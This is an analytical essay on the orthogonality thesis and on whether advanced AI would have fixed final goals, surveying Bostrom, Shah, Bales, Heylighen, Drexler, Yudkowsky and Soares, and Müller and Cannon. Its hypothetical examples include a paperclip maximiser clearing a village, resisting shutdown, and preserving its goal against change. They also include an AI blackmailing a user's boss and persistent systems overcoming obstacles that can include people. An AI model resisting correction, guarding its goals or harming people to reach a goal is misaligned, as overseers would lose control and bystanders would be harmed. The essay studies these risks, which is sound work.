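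An AI might also end up with complete preferences because of how it is trained, regardless of money pumps. Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people generally have to pick one, even when they think the answers can't be compared. The data therefore don't show any gaps in their preferences, and a system trained on the data may rank options that those people would not.

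### How much does exploitation matter?

Adam Bales doubts all three claims that this way of predicting an AI's behaviour depends on: that the AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser will do. Harris summarises Bales's paper, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, for the Global Priorities Institute.

One reason for doubting the first claim is that companies operate in competitive markets and are still exploitable in this technical sense. Their boards often decide by majority vote. Suppose that three directors rank three projects as follows:

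| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan | A | B | C |
| Lopez | B | C | A |
| Moore | C | A | B |

Each director has consistent preferences. But Khan and Moore prefer A to B, Khan and Lopez prefer B to C, and Lopez and Moore prefer C to A. The board as a whole therefore has the same circular preferences as the agent that lost 3. It can still run a successful company, presumably because nobody can repeatedly put these votes to it and charge a fee each time.

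Avoiding exploitation may also be less useful than it sounds. Most possible money pumps will never occur, and guarding against all of them would take an impractical amount of computation. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could still lose everything to someone who knew more about the stock market. It is also unclear whether consistency increases with intelligence, since animals tend to behave more consistently than people do. Bales allows, however, that an AI might come close to avoiding exploitation where it is likely to occur, such as in dealings with humans and other AI systems.

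He rejects the second claim because an agent can violate continuity without ever accepting a guaranteed loss. One example is the paperclip machine that considers human welfare only to break ties. Suppose one plan is certain to produce a million paperclips but will destroy a town, while another spares the town but has a one in a billion chance of producing no paperclips instead of a million. The machine chooses the first plan, because the risk in the second lowers the expected number of paperclips by 0.001. It would do the same however small the risk was. This violates continuity, because the machine prefers a million paperclips with the town intact to a million without it, and continuity therefore requires it to accept some sufficiently small risk to save the town.

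A trader can't make this machine give something up for nothing, because each sacrifice gains it paperclips, at least in expectation. So a machine can be as single-minded as critics fear without being an expected utility maximiser. It always picks the plan it ranks highest, but we can't represent its ranking with a single number for each outcome.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah's objection applies even if all the axioms hold. He points out that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, so we learn almost nothing from the description alone.

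A robot whose arm twitches left or right at random once a second has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories over three seconds. If the actual history is left, right, right, we can give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, and the robot has achieved the highest utility possible. But it has no plans, it doesn't want power, and it wouldn't resist if we switched it off. If it broke down after two seconds, we could give the 1 to the history in which it broke down.

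Even the agent that lost 3 in the money pump may have been rational, because having A after three swaps differs from having had A all along. Perhaps the agent wanted to go round in a circle and was willing to pay for it, as people pay to ride a carousel.

So the theorem alone doesn't predict single-minded pursuit, or any other particular behaviour. Bales rejects the third claim for the same reason. If an AI's utility function gives 0 to every outcome except the one the AI will bring about, we can't use the function to predict what the AI will do, because we have to see what the AI does before we can write the function down.

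Shah also imagines a world in which an AI could predict the result of every action with certainty. It would never have to choose between gambles, so most of the axioms would not apply. The theorem would show little more than that the AI ranks outcomes consistently. But a machine that wanted only paperclips would be at least as dangerous in that world as in ours. So the danger comes from which outcomes the machine ranks highest, and the axioms don't determine that.

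Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed AI systems, and he doesn't conclude that AI systems will be harmless. But he says we have to argue that they will be goal-directed from facts about people and the way they build AI, because we can't derive it from the theorem.

### What training selects for

Some readers think Shah has refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. They read Yudkowsky as starting with an AI that cares about outcomes and arguing that it should then maximise expected utility. This argument is much more plausible, because going round in a circle is wasteful for an agent that cares only about what it ends up with.

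But then we need a reason to think the AI will care mainly about outcomes. The essay *Foom and Doom 2* attributes to Yudkowsky the view that a superintelligence will by default behave like a pure consequentialist, an agent that judges its actions only by their results. A commenter on the essay objects that Yudkowsky never says this.

The best reason seems to be how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, they score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 point for every kilometre it travels. A robot that takes the direct 2 km route scores 8, while one that first drives round a 3 km loop scores 5. If a robot started out with a preference for driving in circles, training would tend to remove it. Shah's strange utility functions are possible in theory,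 but this kind of training would rarely produce them. Evolution has presumably had a similar effect on animals, since those that waste much energy are less likely to survive.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She thinks coherence arguments give advanced AI a push towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This falls short of a proof that advanced AI will behave this way, because other influences, such as the effort it takes to be consistent, could outweigh the push.

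Pressure to be consistent also doesn't determine which preferences an agent ends up with. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences. Depending on which one it reverses, its favourite will be A, B or C. The money pump gives it a reason to reverse one of them, but no reason to choose a particular one. So even if training makes an AI's preferences more consistent, it needn't make them narrower.

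Trainers can also score actions as well as results. They could give the delivery robot the lowest possible mark for any trip on which it drives through a red light, even if the parcel arrives early. Training would then favour robots that deliver quickly and always stop at red lights. *Absolutist AI* (2023) uses this kind of argument to defend AI systems that will not break certain rules, however much good breaking them would do. Some people expect an advanced AI to abandon such rules because they would stop it from maximising its reward. The paper replies that this assumes the reward depends only on the value of outcomes. If it also depends on keeping the rules, the AI has no such incentive to abandon them.

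Results are often easier to score than the steps that led to them. A developer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, but judging every step an AI took in writing it is much harder. So the claim that training selects for consistent pursuit is fairly convincing for tasks like this. However, training acts directly only on the behaviour that developers score. A robot that has learned to deliver parcels within half an hour has had no practice at maximising deliveries over the next thousand years. It might generalise in that direction, but we need a further argument to show that it would.

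### Dividing land between clips and forest

Even a perfect maximiser need not behave like a fanatic. Modern chess programs search for the best move and play far better than any human. They compare only legal moves, so they don't raise money for chess books or copy themselves onto other computers, as Omohundro feared a chess robot might.

A maximiser with much wider choices can also behave moderately if it has the right utility function. Suppose that a machine has 100 units of land to divide between paperclip factories and forest, and that it cares about both. We'll write *c* for the units it gives to clips and *f* for the units it leaves as forest. Here are two utility functions it might have:

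| Clips | Forest | *c* + *f*/2 | √*c* + √*f* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 14.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

With the first function, the machine uses all the land for clips. It does value forest, but each unit it moves from forest to clips gains 1 and loses only 0.5, however little forest is left. With the second function, it divides the land equally, because each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. If the machine had only clips, it would lose about 0.05 and gain 1 by swapping one unit for forest.

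The second machine is as much a maximiser as the first. It would reject a split of 51 to 49 if it could have 50 to 50, although the difference in utility is less than 0.001. It protects some forest because its returns diminish, and would do so even if it gave forest less weight than clips. If its utility were √*c* + ½√*f*, it would still leave 20 units as forest, whereas the first machine, which also gives forest half the weight of clips, leaves none.

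Incomplete preferences would be less reliable here. Suppose a machine wants more clips and more forest but has a preferential gap whenever one plan offers more clips and another offers more forest. It will use all 100 units of land but has no preference about how to split them, so it might divide the land equally or give all of it to clips. An agent can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility and still cut down the whole forest.

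Diminishing returns have a limitation too, because they protect only what the utility function includes. Suppose a village stands on another 10 units of land next to the machine's 100, and the machine's utility is still √*c* + √*f*. If it clears the village, it can use 55 units for clips and 55 for forest, which raises its utility from 14.1 to 14.8. So it clears the village unless the villagers can impose a loss that outweighs this gain, even though the even division of its own land might have made it look reasonable.

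We could add a third term for the villagers to the utility function, but if that term counted occupied houses, for example, the machine might keep the village standing and lock everyone indoors.

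## Does a general intelligence have final goals at all?

The machines in the paperclip, forest and parcel examples all have final goals. In 2014, a participant in the online reading group on Bostrom's book objected that nobody had shown that a general intelligence can have a final goal. The participant thought that human beings, the only general intelligences known at the time, have strong tendencies instead. Simple programs can have goals, but they aren't generally intelligent. So we should check that a general intelligence could have a final goal before we claim that it could have almost any final goal.

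The participant pointed out that human impulses are easy to trigger in ways that no longer help anyone reproduce. For example, a liking for sweet food helped our ancestors find calories, but a woman can still enjoy an artificially sweetened cola when she knows it contains almost none. If she wanted descendants above all and liked sweetness only as a means to them, knowing this should put her off.

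This suggests that having descendants is not her final goal, but she could still have others. She may like sweetness for its own sake. Someone in the reading group similarly replied that humans are not utility maximisers but do have several final goals, which are inconsistent with one another.

It can be hard to tell a tendency from a goal that competes with other goals. Suppose a man says that his family matters most to him, but he answers work emails all weekend. He may want a successful career as well as time with his family, or he may just reach for his phone whenever it buzzes. If he is torn between two goals, he might return to his family once his promotion is secure. If he answers emails out of habit, he will keep doing so after the promotion, but he will do it less if his phone is hidden.

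### What counts as having a goal?

The dispute depends partly on what we mean by having a goal. Armstrong thinks we can attribute a goal to an agent if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals.

This definition is too broad. A marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever we drop it in. All people die, whatever circumstances they start life in, but few have death as a goal. The definition also excludes agents that fail to reach their goals. A beginner at chess loses from almost every position and still wants to win. A participant in the reading group asked how we could distinguish an agent that wants something and fails to get it from one that wants to avoid it. Another answered that this is easy in principle, and linked to a program that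 is meant to identify which of several cartoon heads a user is deliberately controlling. Someone tried it and reported that it was wrong all three times.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different approach, which he called the intentional stance. We treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires given those beliefs. This is useful when a system is too complicated to predict from its physics or design. Two people could attribute different goals to the same system and both be right, as long as both attributions predict its behavior well.

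A stricter account requires the system to contain something that represents the goal and guides its choices. The simple planner that scores each plan by the number of paperclips clearly meets this requirement. Bostrom's remarks about goals come closest to this account.

Finally, a goal might be a useful approximation. A participant in the reading group suggested judging the statement "this system maximises X" by how much simpler it is than a full description of the system and how many errors it adds to our predictions. If it is much simpler and adds few errors, X is approximately the system's goal.

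Here is how a thermostat, a chess engine and a person do on each account:

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar outcomes from different starts | Yes: a cold room and a cool one both reach 20°C | Yes: it wins from many positions | For some outcomes, such as eating every day |
| Intentional stance | Hardly needed, because the wiring is simple | Yes: it wants to win | Yes, but with many goals |
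| Representation that guides choice | Barely: the setting on the dial | Yes: a rule for scoring positions | Partly: plans and intentions, which people often ignore |
| Useful approximation | No: "heats below 20°C" is as short and more exact | Yes, a very good one | Good for an afternoon, poor for a lifetime |

A person has goals on all these accounts, so the claim that humans have only tendencies is too strong. But none of the accounts gives her a single final goal that explains most of what she does, and most don't even separate final goals from instrumental ones. If a woman saves money whatever her income, we don't know whether she wants the money for its own sake or for a holiday. We would have to give her the holiday and see whether she kept saving.

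The accounts of what it is to have a goal that are easiest for a system to satisfy are also the least useful for predicting what it will do in new circumstances. If someone leaves a window open, a thermostat keeps the heating on, but it won't shut the window. A chess engine will find a defence that nobody taught it, but it won't bribe its opponent. Bostrom's prediction that a machine would take over factories and resist being switched off requires a goal that, unlike a thermostat's "goal", leads the machine to find new means in almost any circumstances.

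### The mouse and the cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we can't objectively measure how goal-directed a system is. They think such a measurement only shows how well somebody's model fits the system. Their main target is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, who call a decision goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming it optimises some utility function. For example, if a mouse in a maze nearly always turns towards the cheese, we can predict its turns well by assuming it wants cheese, but if it turns at random, assuming this doesn't help.

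If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than another for finding it, so a mouse searching hard looks the same as one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice zero. That is sensible, since their behaviour gives no evidence of a goal, but one of them may still want cheese.

Even when there is cheese, we can describe the mouse's goal in many ways. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not pursue cheese it couldn't eat until tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard think we can't settle such questions in general without very precise definitions, which would be impractical outside toy examples.

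A second mouse makes the calculation harder. If one mouse moves away from the smell of cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They trained other programs to tell which task each network had learned from the numbers inside it, but these did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal can't be recognised from those numbers.

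This is weak evidence about the goals that matter here. A network that sorts points doesn't choose between means to an end, so it is a stretch to say it has a goal. It would also be easier to find out which task a network has learned by giving it points from each task and seeing which it sorts correctly. If that worked, the difference would be in the network, and the programs would have failed to find it. The paper allows that the programs might have been the wrong kind.

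The paper also cites more interesting evidence from real mice. El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice learn to track their progress through a task. The mice can therefore reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If this is also true of some AI systems, the strict account of having a goal is too strict, and researchers who look inside a system for a representation of its goal may have none to find.

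But a goal can have vague boundaries and still be more than an observer's interpretation, just as some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs a man must have to be bald. We can also move the cheese, or swap it for a carrot, to rule out most of the other things the mouse might want. And a machine that takes a town apart to make paperclips is just as dangerous to the residents whether it wants paperclips in particular or bent wire in general.

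Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions. Their argument is strongest against anyone who observes a system in a few settings, decides what its goal is, and expects it to pursue that goal everywhere. This applies whether the person thinks the goal is harmless or deadly.

### Finding the problem

Some critics trace the problem to the definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that this takes the goals for granted. Giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem to solve, and they think general intelligence starts earlier, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". A baby babbles at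 first and only gradually comes to have things it wants to say, so it doesn't start with the problem of how to say them clearly.

Giving the agent a universal goal that includes all the others doesn't avoid this objection, because whatever it did to achieve some of them would make others harder. Weinbaum and Veitas conclude that an agent has to acquire a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and that acquiring one is itself a kind of intelligence, which they call open-ended intelligence. They see it in evolution, in slime moulds and in the growth of brains.

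The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses this idea against Bostrom. In his review essay *Superintelligence* (2015), he describes a person's goals as constantly shifting ideas, held by her or by other people for her, that have only limited influence on what she does. We could always fit a utility function to her behaviour afterwards, but he compares this to the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, circles added upon circles to match the observed motions of the planets. He also says that children develop by becoming interested in fundamentally different things, as well as by getting better at what they already do. A machine that had to keep maximising its original goal could never develop like this.

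In Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, programmers write the system's goals explicitly. But he says that these goals only guide the system, because other processes inside it also affect what it does and how it redefines its goals. He expects the original goals to end up as little more than a way to get the system started.

However, an agent could find new problems without forming new final goals. A doctor who wanted only to reduce deaths from malaria might discover that villagers were using their mosquito nets for fishing, and would then have a problem that nobody had given her. A paperclip machine would similarly have to discover problems with rust, suppliers and neighbours who object, and these would give it new instrumental goals. To rule the machine out, the critics need to show that an agent can't be good at forming instrumental goals unless it also forms new final ones.

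Weinbaum comes close to claiming this in a message that Goertzel quotes, where he says that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other" and that we can't seriously separate them. This is a plausible account of how minds grow. A child who loves music practises more and develops a better ear. But people can keep a skill after losing the motive that led them to develop it. A chemist who learned her subject out of curiosity could later use it to make poisons for money.

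In the same message, Weinbaum agrees that people could force intelligent agents to follow rigid goals, but he thinks this would distort intelligence and be very dangerous. So although he calls Bostrom's thesis deeply flawed, he seems to accept that a capable machine could have a fixed goal.

Goertzel also grants that the thesis might be true in principle. He compares it to the fact that, according to thermodynamics, your head could in principle turn into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, which nobody worries about. The comparison is imperfect because nobody is trying to make that happen, whereas many people have tried to give machines a fixed goal to maximise, and OpenCog itself starts with explicit goals.

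### Choosing what to want

The physicist David Deutsch thinks a mind is general because it can choose its own aims. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", rather than mechanically turning them into actions as a chatbot turns a prompt into output. He compares this to science, where he thinks we form theories by noticing a problem, guessing at an explanation, and then criticising and testing the guess, not by extracting them from data. Presumably we can choose our aims the same way, by guessing that something is worth doing and then looking for flaws in the idea.

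Deutsch draws strong conclusions from this. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, lists points for his recorded talk, including that AGIs are people, that an AI program is the opposite of an AGI, and that shackling an AGI's thinking would be slavery. The editor's introduction to Deutsch's essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) describes him as pleading for AGI to be free to conjecture, and adds that several other contributors to the book would consider this dangerous.

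If a general intelligence must choose its own motivations, as Deutsch's definition requires, then a paperclip maximiser isn't one. But this would be little comfort if a machine that didn't meet the definition, but excelled at science, strategy and manufacturing, could still turn us into paperclips. Bostrom's thesis is about instrumental intelligence, so he could accept Deutsch's definition of "general" and still worry about such a machine.

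Deutsch could answer that a machine that can't choose its aims would also be bad at science, because both require the same creativity. This is a disagreement about how minds work, and the human evidence is mixed. Scientists often do their best work on problems they chose out of curiosity, but many have also made discoveries while working on problems a government gave them in wartime. Deutsch might say that they chose those problems too, since they could have refused.

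People also choose their motivations for reasons. If a student picks medicine over law because she wants to be useful, being useful was already one of her goals. She might later question that goal too, but at each stage she has to rely on something she isn't questioning at the time, and this could act as her final goal for as long as she relies on it. Whether a superintelligence would eventually question everything it wants is a separate issue.

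### Do intelligent minds need many values?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a biological reason for doubting that intelligence and goals can be separated. A thirsty animal looks for water, while a river that is drying up does nothing to refill itself. Living things have to keep feeding and repairing themselves or they die, and natural selection has eliminated those that did it badly. As a result, animals have many internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they reject the action in place of natural selection, which would otherwise eliminate the animal.

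In Heylighen's account, an animal never adds these mechanisms up into a single score. They work on different things and at different times. A cracking twig can make fear take over from hunger, so an animal approaching food runs away instead. He thinks this inconsistency is useful because it keeps any one value from pushing the animal to extremes and lets it adapt to unexpected events.

Heylighen also argues that an intelligent mind needs values to judge what is relevant. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. An AI looking for the best 500-word answer to a question, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers to consider. No computer could check them all. People manage because their values direct their attention to the few possibilities that matter.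 Heylighen concludes that if we separated a machine's intelligence from its values and made it maximise a single goal, it would have too many possibilities to consider.

But his chess example supports the opposite conclusion. Chess engines can't check every possible game either, yet they beat the best human players while having only one goal, which is to win. They use shortcuts, such as a rule that it is usually bad to lose a queen. These shortcuts work like values, since they direct the search towards promising moves, but the engine will sacrifice its queen if that wins the game. A paperclip maximiser could have thousands of such shortcuts and still have only one final goal.

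Heylighen also imagines a paperclip machine trying to remove every possible obstacle to its plans. It would have to list hurricanes, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and so on, and each solution would create new problems. If it replaced wooden parts with metal ones because of termites, for example, it would have to deal with rust. He is right that the machine could never finish this task. But people have built empires without listing every obstacle, and a machine that removed only the biggest obstacles might well remove humans first.

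His argument does give us a reason to doubt that training would produce a machine with one neat goal. On his account, natural selection favoured only fitness, but it produced animals with many values, none of which is simply fitness. If training works in a similar way, a machine trained to make paperclips might end up wanting many things that had tended to go with making paperclips. This would make a pure paperclip maximiser less likely, but we couldn't assume that the machine's values would include our welfare.

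Heylighen is much more confident than this about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He says they have no goals of their own, because they don't have to keep themselves alive and they get their goals from users. He adds that they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge by learning to predict what people write. He therefore expects that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would look for plausible plans, and he puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero.

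That suggestion seems very unlikely. But in the same paper, Heylighen warns that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects developers to prevent this with further training. If that training is necessary, the values the AI absorbed from human writing were not enough to rule out harmful means. The AI in this example also didn't need a goal of its own, because its user gave it a reasonable one and it found a bad way to achieve it.

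### Ability without an agent

We might also get superhuman abilities without building anything that has final goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that we think of advanced AI as a large collection of services. One service might design a bridge, another check the design, and a third estimate the price. Each would do a limited task and then stop. Other services could develop new ones. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, but no single agent would be in charge of them, and people would still decide what to build.

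If Drexler is right, the question "what does the superintelligence want?" may have no answer, just as "what does the Yellow Pages want?" has none. The plumbers and electricians listed there have goals, but the directory doesn't combine those goals into one.

Drexler's proposal shows that general ability doesn't require a general agent, but people may still want one. Choosing between services, passing work from one to another and checking the results all take time, so a company that wants a bridge may prefer a single system it can tell to build it. Somebody could also connect Drexler's services to a planner with a long-term goal, much as Armstrong imagined connecting an oracle to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

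### Training that rewards persistence

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will create AI systems that behave as if they want things, whether or not anyone intends it. They reason that developers train these systems to succeed at difficult tasks, and that a system that keeps looking for ways round obstacles will succeed more often than one that doesn't. Training therefore strengthens whatever inside the system produces this persistence.

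Some illustrative numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a task contains ten obstacles, and that any approach to an obstacle has a 50% chance of working, whatever has failed before. One system tries a single approach to each obstacle and gives up if it fails. Another tries up to five approaches:

| | Chance of passing one obstacle | Chance of finishing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
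| Tries one approach | 50% | 0.1% |
| Tries up to five | 97% | 73% |

If developers reward only finished tasks, they will reward the persistent system more than 700 times as often, without having to tell it to want anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean that the system would behave like something that wants to succeed, as a chess engine does when it defends its king, without claiming that it would have feelings about its task. On Armstrong's account, this behavior is enough for a goal because the system reaches similar outcomes from different starting points. Dennett would let us call it wanting too. So Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on finding a representation of the goal inside the machine.

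It is also a good reply to Heylighen, who says that nothing in the pressures that shape AI would give it a desire for power. He argues that developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, and that this makes them submissive. But a system that gives up easily isn't very useful. If users want difficult things done, selecting for usefulness will partly mean selecting for the ability to overcome obstacles, which can include people.

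The argument is less convincing as a reason to expect a single final goal that lasts. A plumber may be determined to fix your boiler today and someone else's tomorrow without wanting to fill the world with working boilers. Similarly, a system could learn to pursue its current task and drop it when given another. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require a single goal. They expect training to produce a mixture of strange preferences that nobody chose, and they think a very capable system would act on these at our expense. But persistence on tasks doesn't by itself show that the system will have any preferences that outlast them.

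### Possibility and forecast

The doubt about final goals doesn't defeat the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possible minds. As Arbital points out, the thesis needs only one possible agent for each goal, so it could be true even if no human has a final goal and no language model ever will. A critic has to show that nothing with great instrumental intelligence could have a final goal. Heylighen's argument about relevance is a serious attempt to show this, but it fails if a mind can use many shortcuts to pursue one goal.

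The doubt is a much stronger objection to the forecast that a superintelligence will pursue a single goal. The only general intelligences the reading group had as examples seem to have many goals, which conflict and change with the situation, so we shouldn't treat a single lasting goal as the normal case and ask critics to explain the exceptions. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to have such a goal should explain what in its design or training would produce it.

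A superintelligence could be dangerous even if it had no settled goal. A participant in the reading group argued that an AI with vague goals that later began to maximise paperclips would be about as bad as one that wanted paperclips from the start. Another replied that it would be dangerous only if it kept wanting paperclips for long enough, and that an AI with changeable goals was unlikely to settle on something so arbitrary. This participant thought it was more likely to settle on what Omohundro expected almost any AI to seek, such as survival and resources. But an AI that wanted resources for their own sake would be no safer for us than one that wanted them to make paperclips.

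## Would a superintelligence reconsider its goal?

A superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips could read every work of moral philosophy, including good arguments that paperclips aren't worth anyone's life. Bostrom expects that it would carry on making paperclips anyway, which many people find hard to believe. His reason is goal-content integrity: an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals from changing, because it will probably achieve more of what it wants now if its future self wants the same thing.

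In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a paperclip machine that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To add our own numbers, suppose it predicts that it will make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal but only a thousand if it switches. The only standard it has at that moment for comparing the two futures is the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal. If it switched, it would later approve of having done so, but that doesn't affect the decision it makes now.

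A machine that always picks the option with the most paperclips will normally choose to remain a paperclip maximiser, whether or not changing its goal would be irrational. This argument therefore doesn't depend on the rule that rational agents must keep their goals, a rule that Southan, Ward and Semler reject.

### When a change of goal pays

Bostrom names four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is social signalling. A steel company may refuse to trade with a machine that cares only about paperclips, because the machine will cheat whenever cheating would get it more paperclips. If the machine makes keeping its word a final goal and lets the company verify the change, they can do business. Miller and colleagues describe a more drastic example, an AGI that rewrites itself to care about what its programmers want.

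Other agents may also care what the machine wants. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the machine obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that this might not work on a machine that follows functional decision theory, a newer and disputed approach that its supporters designed partly to resist blackmail.

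An agent can also have preferences about its own goals. For example, it might want to become an agent that acts out of compassion.

Bostrom's last exception is that a machine may delete part of its utility function if storing that part uses too many resources. Suppose the function includes a long rule for counting paperclips made of gold. Storing the rule uses computing power that could produce 50 more paperclips a year. Each year there is a one in a million chance that the rule will matter, and it would then be worth a million paperclips. Keeping the rule therefore gains one paperclip a year on average and loses 50, so the machine should delete it.

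The paperclip machine might change its goal to make a better impression on others, give in to a threat or save storage space, but in each case it would do so for the sake of paperclips. A machine that changed its goal because it wished to become compassionate would already want something besides paperclips. So these exceptions give little reason to expect a good moral argument to change the machine's goal.

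### People who change direction

People do sometimes abandon their deepest commitments. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child. She may not particularly like children, but she predicts she will come to love this one for its own sake. Bostrom suggests she may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or she may want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept the new goals that come with them. He also thinks people often let their final goals drift because they don't know exactly what they are.

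In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls the usual view the finality argument. To justify changing its final goal, an agent would need a higher goal, and by definition it has none. An obvious objection is that if people can change their final goals, machines should be able to as well. Defenders of the argument reply that human minds are an inconsistent mixture of instincts and social influences, while engineers can program a machine more consistently. They say that a woman who devotes years to a political cause and then gives it up for her family never had a single final goal.

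This reply works for a machine with a utility function that somebody wrote, but not for one whose training left it with goals as mixed as ours, which seems a more likely result of current methods. Such a machine might change its goals for the same reasons people do.

Totschnig also considers the objection that willingness to reconsider one's goals is a sign of intelligence. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who suspects that this willingness increases with intelligence, because a better understanding of reality may reveal that old goals were misguided or even undefined. Bostrom would answer that we are treating a human habit as a feature of all intelligence. Totschnig grants that this has some merit, since we have only known our own kind of intelligence and can't easily tell which of its features are general.

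### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence depends on a change of meaning. They set out the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction, for example).

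Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if we read each one charitably. But to do that, we have to read "intelligence" as general intelligence in the first premise, because the machine has to outdo us at nearly everything before we lose control of it, and as instrumental intelligence in the second. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because the two premises use the word in different senses.

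They then check whether both premises can be true if "intelligence" means the same thing in each. If it means general intelligence, they think the second premise fails. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a waste of time. A superintelligence is better than us at thinking in general, so it should be able to do the same.

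If the single meaning is instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon think the first premise is doubtful. Programs that play chess and Go already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their games, and nobody expects them to take over the world. To be dangerous, a chess program would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply, its opponent's psychology and its own survival. An adult steps outside the game in this way when she lets a small child win so that they both enjoy themselves. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as part of general intelligence. They ask why a machine that can work out that power stations are relevant would not also work out that it should reflect on its goals.

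They illustrate this with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example seems to support the other side, because the general reconsiders every battle only in order to win the war. A paperclip machine could likewise redefine its problems from hour to hour, moving from wire to power stations to human psychology, without reconsidering its goal of making paperclips.

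Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts that believers in the danger allow it to have. It can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. But apparently it can't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the others.

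### The authors' exchange with their readers

After the paper came out, its authors asked readers of an online forum to look for mistakes, and one reader defended the list of thoughts with a story. A man has excellent evidence that he is living in a simulation and that everyone he meets is a mindless character. All the real people, including his children, are in prison. They will go free if white wins a particular game of Go, and suffer for ever if black wins. The man would gladly rob a simulated bank to bribe the black player to lose. If someone told him that some things are more important than Go, he would ask what could be more important than this game.

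The man's reasoning is sound, so a narrow focus on Go needn't be a sign of stupidity. But he focuses on it because he loves his children. As the reader said, the story needs such a motive only because we are human, and an agent that cared only about Go would not need one.

The same reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI say only that a superintelligence could escape human control, not that it would. The authors agreed that their first premise might be stronger than necessary. They offered a new version, which says that there is an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligence that is out of control and could have any goals. They still doubted that one system could meet both conditions.

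The main disagreement was over the authors' claim that the orthogonality thesis, as they interpret it, implies that a machine cannot consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader replied that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. The reader's interpretation is better, because the thesis is about what an agent wants and does not limit what it can think about.

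The critics also said that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and allowed that an agent might need some immovable goal to judge anything at all. This concession is significant because, if every agent needs such a goal, the critics have to show that making paperclips could not be it. They said only that they had looked for a sound argument that AI poses an existential risk and failed to find one, and did not claim that there is no such risk.

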